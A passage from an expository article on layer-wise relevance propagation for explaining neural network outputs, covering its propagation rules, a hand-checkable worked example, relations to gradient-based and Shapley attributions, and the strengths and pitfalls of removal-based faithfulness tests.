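# Layer-wise relevance propagation: its variants, residual terms and the faithfulness of attributions

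## What relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining one output of a neural network, such as the score an image classifier gives to "rooster" for a photograph. It works backward from that output, layer by layer, until every input feature (a pixel, a word, the activity of a gene) has a score, called its relevance. Relevance is positive for features that raised the output and negative for those that lowered it. In the simplest case, the scores add up to the output.

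Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in July 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, to measure how much each pixel of an image contributes to a classifier's decision. They wanted to explain each image separately, using classifiers that other people had already trained. Their examples ranged from handwritten digits to a pre-trained network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

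A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron holds a number, its activation. To compute the activation of neuron j, the network multiplies every activation x_i in the previous layer by a weight w_ij, adds up the products, and usually adds a constant, the bias b_j. It then applies an activation function to the total, z_j, such as the standard rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The product x_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j.

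If the whole model were one weighted sum, feature i would contribute x_i w_i to the output, and explaining the model would take no special method. Deep networks stack many such sums with nonlinear steps in between. VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers, has 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations for a single image (Samek, Arras and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*). LRP also splits weighted sums into the contributions of their terms, but does so one neuron at a time.

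### The basic rule and conservation

Take a layer without biases, so that z_j = Σ_k x_k w_kj, and suppose that neuron j already has relevance R_j. The basic propagation rule, LRP-0, gives neuron i the fraction of R_j that matches its share of z_j. Neuron i usually feeds several neurons, so the rule adds up what comes back from all of them:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

To start, the user chooses one output neuron, sets its relevance equal to its value, and sets the relevance of the other output neurons to zero. For a classifier, this value is normally the score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of language-model failures, instead starts from the difference between two scores to explain why the model preferred one continuation to another.

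The activation function does not appear in the formula and affects the result only through the size of the activations, and hence through R_j. A neuron whose ReLU output is zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it has zero relevance and drops out of the sum.

LRP-0 has the property of conservation: total relevance is the same before and after a layer. The proof needs two lines.

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

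= Σ_j (R_j / z_j) Σ_i x_i w_ij = Σ_j R_j

The second line swaps the order of the two sums. The inner sum is then z_j, which cancels the denominator. Repeating the argument from the output down to the input shows that the input scores add up to the output.

Conservation does not guarantee that relevance scores are right, and Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample in the same paper that proposed it. If a rule distributes relevance according to the absolute size of each contribution, the totals still match, but every input gets the same sign as the output. A feature that counted against the prediction then looks like evidence for it. Infinitely many sets of scores add up to any given output, so identifying the right one requires an argument for the particular rule, or a test such as deleting features in order of their scores and watching the output.

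LRP-0 also produces very large scores of both signs when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by z_j, which is then close to zero. The ε, γ and αβ rules modify the formula partly for this reason.

### A worked example

*Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) includes a figure of a network small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, both equal to 1, two hidden neurons with ReLU, one output and no biases.

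| Hidden neuron | Contribution of input 1 | Contribution of input 2 | Total z | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | −5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Both output weights are 1, so the output is 1 + 1 = 2. Going backward, each hidden neuron supplied half of that total and gets relevance 1. The first hidden neuron then passes 2/1 × 1 = 2 to input 1 and −1/1 × 1 = −1 to input 2. The second passes −5 to input 1 and 6 to input 2. Adding up by input:

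Input 1: 2 − 5 = −3

Input 2: −1 + 6 = 5

LRP-0 therefore gives the scores [−3, 5], which sum to 2 as conservation requires. The score of 5 is correct even though it exceeds the output of 2. The second hidden neuron's activation of 1 is the sum of 6 and −5, and the scores reflect both terms.

Vukadin and colleagues compare this network with one whose second hidden neuron has the weights (−1, 2) instead of (−5, 6). The two networks have the same activations and output, but LRP-0 gives the second network's inputs different scores, [1, 1]. The scores therefore depend on the individual weighted inputs to a neuron as well as on its activation.

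### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

A gradient, by contrast, measures how fast the output would change if one input changed slightly. In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is its weight regardless of the feature's value, so it can't show whether the feature contributed to a particular output. In the worked example, the gradient is (−3, 5), which matches the LRP-0 scores only because both inputs equal 1. Doubling the inputs raises the output to 4 and leaves the gradient unchanged, but the LRP-0 scores become (−6, 10), which again sum to the output.

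For every network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, LRP-0 is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. The relevance of neuron j can be written as its activation times a coefficient, R_j = x_j c_j. An active ReLU neuron has x_j = z_j, so the denominator in the rule cancels and leaves R_i = x_i Σ_j w_ij c_j, where the sum runs over active neurons. This sum is the chain rule for the gradient. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) states the equivalence for the ε rule, whose added constant is small enough to neglect. A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), adds the condition that the network has no biases, but the derivation does not need this condition if z_j includes the bias. Biases do affect the comparison with Integrated Gradients.

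Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, requires a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. The scores sum to the difference between the outputs at the two points. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that the averaging is unnecessary for a bias-free ReLU network with a baseline of zero. Scaling the input of such a network scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line and one gradient replaces the usual 20 to 300. Integrated Gradients from zero thus also gives [−3, 5] in the example. From the baseline (1, 0) it gives [0, 0], because only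 the second feature changes between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the output is 2 at both points. LRP doesn't require the user to choose a baseline, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) classes it among methods with an implicit one. For LRP-0 on a bias-free ReLU network, the equality with Integrated Gradients from zero shows that this implicit baseline is zero.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The method adds features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages each feature's credit over all possible orders. Here, absent features are set to zero. In the example, input 1 alone produces an output of 2, input 2 alone produces 6, and both together produce 2. Adding input 1 first gives credits of [2, 0], and adding input 2 first gives [−4, 6], so the averages are [−1, 3]. These differ from LRP-0's [−3, 5] because removing an input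 switches off a hidden neuron, the second one at (1, 0) and the first one at (0, 1). LRP-0 divides up the output using the pattern of active neurons at the actual input, and never evaluates the network at those other points. The number of evaluations needed for exact Shapley values doubles with every added feature, and Sarpong and Commey regard them as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

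Both answers are calculated correctly, and such disagreement also occurs outside toy networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone who reports an attribution has to state the method and baseline used, because the word "contribution" does not specify either.

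### From one rule to a family, and what people use it for

On a ReLU network, LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input, so propagating relevance with this rule alone adds very little. In deep networks the gradient tends to vary erratically from one input to the next. Samek and colleagues warn that this makes LRP-0 noisy too, and they would use it only for simple functions, such as the topmost layers of an image classifier. Propagation is more useful when the rule can differ between layers. A user can damp weak or contradictory contributions in one layer and favour positive ones in another, and the calculation still takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. However, somebody has to choose the rules, and choose them again for each new architecture.

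Some of the evidence that the choice helps comes from language models. Researchers often use activation patching to find which internal component of a model is responsible for a behaviour. They run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt, and record how the output changes. This measures a causal effect directly but takes a separate run for every component. An approximation that needs less compute multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced that gradient with the LRP coefficient (the c_j of the derivation above), using rules designed for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They compared both approximations with patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere, one gives the other an object, and the model must name the recipient.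 For the feed-forward (MLP) layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the patching results was 0.006 for the gradient version and 0.956 for the LRP version.

The paper's abstract highlights those two numbers, and the gap was widest for feed-forward layers and the residual stream, the running sum that links a transformer's layers. Several of the researchers also work at the Technical University of Berlin, where LRP was partly developed, so they may be inclined to favor it. Still, the LRP version did better across eight models from four families, and it was tested by intervening on the model. It is much harder to pass that test by accident than to produce a heatmap that looks right to a viewer.

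Other current uses of LRP also go beyond highlighting pixels. *CRANE* (2026) uses LRP to estimate how much single neurons contribute to a multilingual model's output in a given language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes the relevance of individual tokens while the model is running, to reduce false statements. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) traces the output of a weather model back to its input grid. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses LRP as its main attribution method for models of gene activity. For each architecture, it selects the combination of rules that scored best on a faithfulness test.

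*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), from a group centred on Berlin, points out that researchers now use attributions to correct and steer models. A score that doesn't reflect how the model works is therefore more harmful than when it only gave a misleading picture, because it introduces a fault into the procedure built on it.

### What "residual" and "normalisation" refer to

"Residual" can refer to relevance that no input feature receives. Biases are the usual cause. If the second hidden neuron in the worked example has a bias of 1, its activation rises to 2 and the output to 3. The inputs still receive −3 and 5, which sum to 2. The remaining 1 belongs to the bias, and Bach and colleagues call it "residual bias relevance". Stabilisers, the small constants that some rules add to the denominator, also absorb relevance. In papers, "conserving relevance" often means conserving it apart from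 these losses.

Residual networks are unrelated to that shortfall and get their name from skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block computes F(x), the next layer receives x + F(x), so F only has to learn the difference. Hesse and colleagues note that a skip connection amounts to appending an identity matrix to a layer's weight matrix, which passes the input on unchanged. Transformers contain skip connections throughout, and the "residual stream" of a language model is the running sum these additions produce. A plain network with biases can leave plenty of relevance unassigned, and a network with many skip connections need not leave any if it has no biases.

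In theoretical papers the residual may instead be the remainder of a Taylor expansion. The expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a constant plus one term per input, and the remainder is the approximation error. For the function x · y expanded at zero, the remainder is the whole function, since neither variable has any effect when the other is zero. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) expands each neuron separately rather than the whole network at once. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so its remainder is zero, and moving the reference point toward zero yields LRP-0. The derivation assumes that a neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a constant. The chapter by Samek and colleagues uses ε for the Taylor remainder and, some pages later, for the stabiliser.

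"Normalisation" can refer to a step in the attribution method or to a layer in the network being explained. Relevance normalisation, the attribution step, divides relevance or contributions by a quantity computed from the network instead of a number the user would have to tune. Normalisation layers, commonly BatchNorm and LayerNorm, rescale the network's activations. After training, BatchNorm applies a fixed rescaling, which users typically merge into the neighbouring layer's weights before applying LRP. LayerNorm computes its mean and variance separately for each input, which makes each feature's output depend on the other features and breaks conservation unless a special rule handles it.

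Many papers also normalise finished scores for display. Bach and colleagues divide by the largest absolute score so that every value fits a colour scale from −1 to 1. In the worked example, this turns [−3, 5] into [−0.6, 1]. Dividing preserves the ranking and the signs, but the scores now sum to 0.4 instead of the output of 2, so a check of conservation has to use the raw values.

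## How faithfulness is measured

Nobody knows the correct relevance scores for a trained network, so researchers test attributions indirectly, usually by removing features. If a method has found the pixels or words that a model relies on, removing them should change the output more than removing others. Bach and colleagues flipped binary pixels in order of their relevance, a test still known as pixel flipping in many papers. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015).

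### Removal tests step by step

1. Compute the scores for one output and rank the features, or patches of neighbouring features, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature with a value meant to carry no information, such as black or random colours, and run the network again.
3. Leave that feature replaced, replace the next one as well, and continue for L steps, recording the output each time.
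4. Summarise the curve of outputs as an area.

If a relevance ranking is faithful, removing the most relevant features first (MoRF) should make the output fall quickly. Removing the least relevant features first (LeRF) should leave the output almost unchanged until late in the test.

The area over the MoRF perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop from the original output. Let x be the original input and x_MoRF(k) the same input after k removals, with x_MoRF(0) = x:

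AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0..L} [f(x) − f(x_MoRF(k))]

The area between perturbation curves (ABPC) compares the two orders:

ABPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0..L} [f(x_LeRF(k)) − f(x_MoRF(k))]

Researchers average both over a dataset, and higher is better.

Samek and colleagues divided each photograph into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and filled each removed patch with uniformly random colours. They stopped after removing 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated each run ten times to even out the effect of the random colours. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, LRP had a larger AOPC than both gradient-based sensitivity maps and deconvolution, an older technique for projecting activations back to the pixels. All five researchers had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP, although they kept LRP's earlier settings instead of tuning them for the test.

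The researchers included a random order as a baseline, and on one dataset the sensitivity maps did worse than random. The classifier had been trained on a different collection of scenes, and they suspected that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images. AOPC also correlated with accuracy over the training of a single network. Comparing AOPC values across networks is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to compare methods, including a random order, on the same network.

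### The test on the worked example

In the two-input network of the worked example, removing an input can simply mean setting it to zero. That gives four possible states.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LRP-0 gives the scores [−3, 5], so MoRF removes input 2 first and the outputs are 2, 2 and 0. LeRF removes input 1 first, and the outputs are 2, 6 and 0.

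AOPC = (0 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 2/3

ABPC = (0 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 4/3

Input 2 has a score of 5, but removing it leaves the output at 2. The second hidden neuron falls from 1 to 0, while the first rises from 1 to 2 because input 2 no longer inhibits it. The ranking still gives the best possible ABPC, since the only other order gives −4/3.

ABPC depends only on the order of the scores. Every rule that ranks input 2 first gets an ABPC of 4/3, whether it produces [−3, 5], the Shapley values [−1, 3], or the implausible [−1000, 0.001]. A rule that gives both inputs the same score gets 4/3 or −4/3, depending on how the software breaks ties.

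Leave-one-out also removes features, but separately, restoring each before removing the next:

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here leave-one-out gives [2 − 6, 2 − 2] = [−4, 0]. These scores sum to −4 although the output is 2, because the method has no conservation property. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a Shapley value estimated from a single combination of features, in which all the others are present. It can therefore miss redundant features. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

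Some tests use the size of the scores. Infidelity adds up the scores of the removed features, subtracts the actual drop in output, squares the difference and averages the result over a chosen set of removals. Lower values are better. The table shows infidelity for the example twice, first over the two single removals and then over those two plus the removal of both inputs.

| Method | Scores | ABPC | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, all three removals |
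|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | [−3, 5] | 4/3 | 13 | 8.7 |
| Shapley values | [−1, 3] | 4/3 | 9 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | [−4, 0] | 4/3 | 0 | 12 |

ABPC doesn't distinguish between the three methods. Infidelity does, but leave-one-out goes from a perfect score to the worst of the three when the test also removes both inputs at once. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three common criteria, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept.

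### Insertion, deletion and correlation with leave-one-out

Deletion is a MoRF test that reports the area under the output curve, so a low value is good. Insertion starts from a blank reference image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a high value is good. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, point out that both depend only on the order of the scores. They use this to train an attribution network by optimising the two areas directly. A good deletion score for such a method shows only that training worked, so any further claim about its attributions needs a different test.

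If insertion and LeRF use the same replacement and run to the end, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve reversed, because keeping only the top k pixels is the same as removing all the less relevant ones. In the example, insertion gives 0, 6, 2. The insertion area minus the deletion area therefore equals ABPC, apart from how each formula treats the endpoints. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference as its faithfulness score.

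Reporting only the difference between the LeRF and MoRF areas can hide the fact that they favour different methods. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, tested attributions for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, by setting 196 patches to zero one at a time. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an existing method was slightly better at finding the patches that mattered most, with a MoRF area of 0.161 against 0.165 for their own method. Their method was better at recognising the patches that didn't matter, with a LeRF area of 0.548 against 0.530, and therefore had the better difference.

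Tests also differ in how much of the curve they count. *Playing the Network Backward* reports the area over the first 5% and the first 20% of the MoRF curve, whereas *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first and continues to 90%. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at the beginning and then stalled, so a test that counted only the start of the curve would have ranked it first. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network without removing the object, and reports that LRP and occlusion did not encounter them.

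Leave-one-out can also serve as the reference. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) masks each token of a text in turn, records the change in the predicted class's score, and computes the Pearson correlation between these changes and an attribution's scores. It then averages the correlations over all texts. Leave-one-out needs one run of the network per feature, which is practical for a sentence but slow for an image.

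You et al. compared two versions of LRP for transformers. AttnLRP passes relevance through the attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token takes from the others, while CP-LRP treats those weights as constants. On short film reviews, the two tests favoured different versions. CP-LRP correlated better with leave-one-out (0.52 against 0.22), but AttnLRP had the larger gap between LeRF and MoRF (0.83 against 0.79).

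### Replacement values and patch size

A network needs a value at every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing it, and the network may react to the replacement. For example, a black square on a photograph hides what was there and also adds four sharp edges that the training images did not have. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared pixel flipping guided by attributions with random masking, using zeros and random noise as replacements. Part of the fall in output came from the lost information and part from isolated pixels unlike anything in the training data, but the test measures only the combined effect.

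Patch size matters for the same reason. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) reports experiments in which scattered noise disturbed predictions more than changes confined to one detailed region. A method with speckled scores may therefore get a steep MoRF curve because its ranking scatters replacements across the image. Larger patches reduce this effect but can't test the ranking of pixels within a patch. *Playing the Network Backward* uses both scales in separate tests, removing single values in batches of 1,568 in one and patches of 39 × 39 pixels in the other. These patches have about 19 times the area of those Samek and colleagues used in 2015.

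Filling removed patches with realistic content should keep the image closer to the training data. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a removal test that does this with an image generator. The test's ranking of attribution methods differed considerably from the rankings produced by simpler replacements, especially for convolutional networks. For a vision transformer, it agreed with the rankings from blurring and filling with the average colour, which suggests that unfamiliar images affect transformers less. When the rankings disagreed, people overwhelmingly preferred the attribution that the new test had ranked first.

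People's preference for an explanation is weak evidence that it is faithful, because they judge whether it looks sensible. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document and then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A faithful explanation of those answers would give the question little weight, and most readers would think the explanation was wrong. When a test removes part of an input and fills the gap with generated content, a good generator may restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove.

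#### ROAD and the shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that a removal test can also go wrong because the location of the removed pixels can reveal the class. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and an attribution method correctly marks the object. Blacking out the object leaves a hole in the same place, so a classifier that can use the hole's position stays accurate, and the correct attribution scores poorly on the MoRF test.

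The problem is most direct in ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which trains a new classifier on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Rong and colleagues split the class information left in an altered image x′ into three terms, where C is the class, M is the mask that marks the removed pixels, and I measures shared information:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second only if the mask is hard to reconstruct from the altered image. If removed pixels are given a colour used nowhere else, the altered image shows exactly which pixels were removed, so the third term is zero and the result includes all the information in the mask's shape.

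Remove and Debias (ROAD) fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise, which makes the edges of the hole hard to find. MoRF and LeRF, which had often ranked methods in contradictory orders, agreed much better with this fill. Retraining then made little difference to the results, and skipping it saved up to 99% of the computation. ROAD has become a common choice, but it is only one way to replace pixels, and a network can still respond to the blur it leaves.

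#### Replacements that favour one method

A removal test may favour an attribution method that makes the same assumption about what should replace the removed pixels. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) acknowledges that its removal test blurs patches and that occlusion, one of the methods it compares, also computes its scores by blurring patches. It therefore adds a control run that fills the patches with the average colour. Replacing pixels with zero could similarly favour LRP-0, because zero is that method's implicit baseline on a bias-free ReLU network. Switching to the average colour may not help, since image classifiers commonly subtract the average colour from their input, which turns it into zero.

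*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of replacement because earlier work had found that faithfulness scores depend on which replacement is used. Some tests for language models remove part of each token in proportion to its attribution score. These tests remove different amounts of information for methods whose scores are distributed differently, which makes the methods hard to compare. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting for the expected information loss before comparing the methods.

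Interpreting a removal score requires knowing what replaced the removed parts of the input, the patch size, the order of removal, the share of the input removed, and whether the curve tracks the raw class score or the softmax probability. The last detail matters because the probability can fall when a competing class's score rises.

### Does a removal test only compare two attribution methods?

Ju and colleagues object to removal tests in principle. A test that deletes a single token and records the drop in output computes that token's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out is itself an attribution method, so in their view the test measures only how similar two attribution methods are, not faithfulness.

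Ju and colleagues supported this claim with three methods applied to a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with likely alternatives proposed by BERT, a language model. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing the remaining words with padding tokens. They then calculated AOPC using replacements similar to those in each method.

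| Method | Deleting words | Substituting likely words | Padding unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scored best on the test that resembled it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare attribution methods. Vukadin and colleagues repeat the objection and add that an attribution explains the present input and need not show how to change that input to alter the output.

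The results of You and colleagues count against the strongest version of this argument. If a removal test only measured similarity to leave-one-out, leave-one-out should score highest. On the short reviews, its gap between LeRF and MoRF was 0.78, below both versions of LRP. On longer reviews it was 3.14, while AttnLRP reached 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75. After the first step, a removal test evaluates inputs with several features missing, which leave-one-out never evaluates.

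The test can still be seen as comparing a method's ordering with an ideal one, even if leave-one-out doesn't give that ideal. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) takes this view and recommends two baselines, a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find. It notes that the best order can itself count as a valid explanation. The two baselines let us measure how much of the possible improvement over chance a method achieves, which we can't tell from an AOPC alone.

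Shanklin and colleagues reply more generally that a list of scores does not determine how it should be interpreted. It may mean that the output would fall without the top features, that those features alone would sustain it, or that each score predicts the size of a change. "Accurate" has no definite meaning until someone picks one of these claims and the set of inputs it covers. When tests disagree, it is often because they test different claims, and the choice of claim has to depend on the intended use.

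I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it concedes a good deal to Ju and colleagues.

 

A removal score supports a limited claim, such as that blacking out the pixels one method ranks highest lowers the class score faster than blacking out those another method ranks highest. A claim that a method is faithful in general requires the result to hold for several ways of replacing the removed pixels, including some that resemble none of the methods under test.

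### Attributions that ignore the last layers

A removal test examines one output at a time, so it can give a high score to an attribution that would look the same for any other output. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that many methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rule produce such attributions.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a randomisation check that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and recomputes the attribution. Since the last layer determines the predicted class, a faithful attribution should change. In a later study, the attributions from several methods, including common versions of LRP, hardly changed.

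The explanation is easiest to see for LRP-α1β0, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Each neuron divides its relevance into non-negative shares that add up to 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% and 60%. The table shows two cases, one starting with all the relevance on the first neuron and the other with all of it on the second.

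| Layers passed | Start on first neuron | Start on second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 0] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [0.70, 0.30] | [0.40, 0.60] |
| 2 | [0.61, 0.39] | [0.52, 0.48] |
| 3 | [0.583, 0.417] | [0.556, 0.444] |

The gap shrinks to 30% of its size with every layer, so the starting point soon makes almost no difference. In a real network the shares vary between layers, but Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices still converges, under mild conditions, to a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so choosing another class can change the scale or sign of the heatmap but not its pattern. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron connects only to a small neighbourhood.

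Sixt and colleagues sent random relevance vectors backward from a late layer in each of three networks: a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which has skip connections. They used 200 images per network and calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Every modified rule they tested reached at least 0.99 except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference input), though LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the LRP-α1β0 heatmaps for the two classes were almost identical on VGG-16.

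LRP-0 does not converge because it is equivalent to gradient × input, whose matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it converged when Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing. The finding therefore applies to particular rules, not to LRP as a whole.

The convergence problem still affects some of the proposed repairs. Using LRP-0 in the final dense layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers made VGG-16 heatmaps respond to randomisation, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions. On ResNet-50 the convergence remained. Contrastive LRP subtracts a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. This makes the result more specific to the class, but Sixt and colleagues argue that both heatmaps still have the original problem.

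Removal tests can fail to detect that a heatmap ignores the class, because most images in the usual benchmarks show one main object. A heatmap that marks conspicuous contours regardless of the class will mark that object, and removing it lowers the class score. Retraining the model after removal doesn't solve the problem either. Sixt and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation scored about equally badly in ROAR, both below a random baseline, although only Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers.

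Vukadin and colleagues later showed that a method can score well on a perturbation test while barely distinguishing the target class from others. On VGG-16, LRP-α1β0 scored 0.199 on ROAD in MoRF order, where lower is better, and they could not confirm a difference between it and the best method. They also combined four images into a mosaic, two of them from the target class, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on those two. LRP-α1β0 put 50.6% there, compared with 50% for a uniform heatmap. Contrastive LRP put 83.3% there, so the subtraction helps locate the target-class images. The mosaic test doesn't measure whether the details within each image depend on the class, which Sixt and colleagues had also criticized.

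Some evaluation suites now include class sensitivity. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses nine metrics, one of which compares the attributions for the target class and a random class. It treats a similarity near 1 as a sign of class insensitivity. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because heatmaps of random noise would also differ between classes.

### Global Attribution Evaluation

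Vukadin and colleagues proposed Global Attribution Evaluation (GAE) to combine faithfulness, robustness and class sensitivity in one number. It multiplies a local consistency score, LC, by a contrastiveness score, C:

GAE = LC · C

Local consistency starts with a removal test whose pixel order does not depend on the attribution being evaluated. At each of ten steps, GAE multiplies the input by the gradient, takes absolute values, and sets the pixels with the largest results to zero. A second run zeroes the pixels with the smallest results instead. GAE therefore tests every attribution method on the same sequence of altered images.

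GAE recomputes the attribution after every step and measures its similarity to the original map A_0, where ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values:

sim_t = 1 − ‖A_0 − A_t‖ / (‖A_0‖ + ‖A_t‖)

Let d_A be the gap in similarity between the two runs at each step, and d_o the corresponding gap in the network's output, divided by the original output. The robustness part is high when the attribution changes about as much as the output does:

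LC_R = 1 − 2‖d_o − d_A‖ / (‖d_o‖ + ‖d_A‖)

For the faithfulness part, GAE adds up the maps of input times gradient from each run and subtracts one total from the other. In the resulting map, I, positive values mark areas of high impact:

LC_F = Σ A_0 · sign(I) / ‖A_0‖

LC is the average of LC_R and LC_F, or zero if that average is negative.

The contrastiveness measure uses a mosaic of one target image and three others. A map S is 1 on the target image and 2p_n/p_t − 1 on each other image, where p_t and p_n are the probabilities the network assigns to the target class and to the other image's class when given the target image alone. The value on another image is close to −1 if its class is unrelated to the target image and rises toward 1 if the network also assigns that class a high probability.

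C = max(0, Σ A_mosaic · S / ‖A_mosaic‖)

GAE is the product of local consistency and contrastiveness, so a method that scores near zero on one gets a low GAE even if it scores well on the other. On VGG-16, LRP-α1β0 has a respectable local consistency of 0.318, but its contrastiveness is 0.003 and its GAE is 0.001.

Ju and colleagues' objection still applies to GAE, because GAE uses another attribution method, input times gradient, to decide which pixels matter. GAE also discards negative relevance before scoring. In the worked example, [−3, 5] and [−1, 3] both become [0, 1] after scaling, and the leave-one-out scores [−4, 0] have no positive values to evaluate.

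Vukadin and colleagues introduced GAE in the same paper as their own propagation rule, absLRP, which scored highest on GAE for VGG-16 and a vision transformer. On ResNet-50, contrastive LRP scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. absLRP starts with negative relevance on the competing classes, the kind of design a contrastiveness score rewards. Its first place on the vision transformer depends on the choice of metric, since ROAD in MoRF order placed it seventh of eight methods.

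## Choosing a propagation rule and its parameters

LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The other common rules add a term to the denominator or weight positive and negative contributions differently, and most have a parameter that the user must set. In the formulas below, c_ij = x_i w_ij is a contribution, and its positive and negative parts are c⁺_ij = max(0, c_ij) and c⁻_ij = min(0, c_ij).

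### The ε rule and its link to gradients

LRP-ε adds a stabiliser to the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j c_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The ε term takes the sign of z_j, so it always moves the denominator away from zero. With ε = 0.1, a neuron whose total is 10 passes on 99% of its relevance, while a neuron whose total is 0.1 passes on only half. The rule damps neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, which are the ones that give LRP-0 its extreme scores. No input receives the relevance that ε absorbs, so a large ε breaks conservation.

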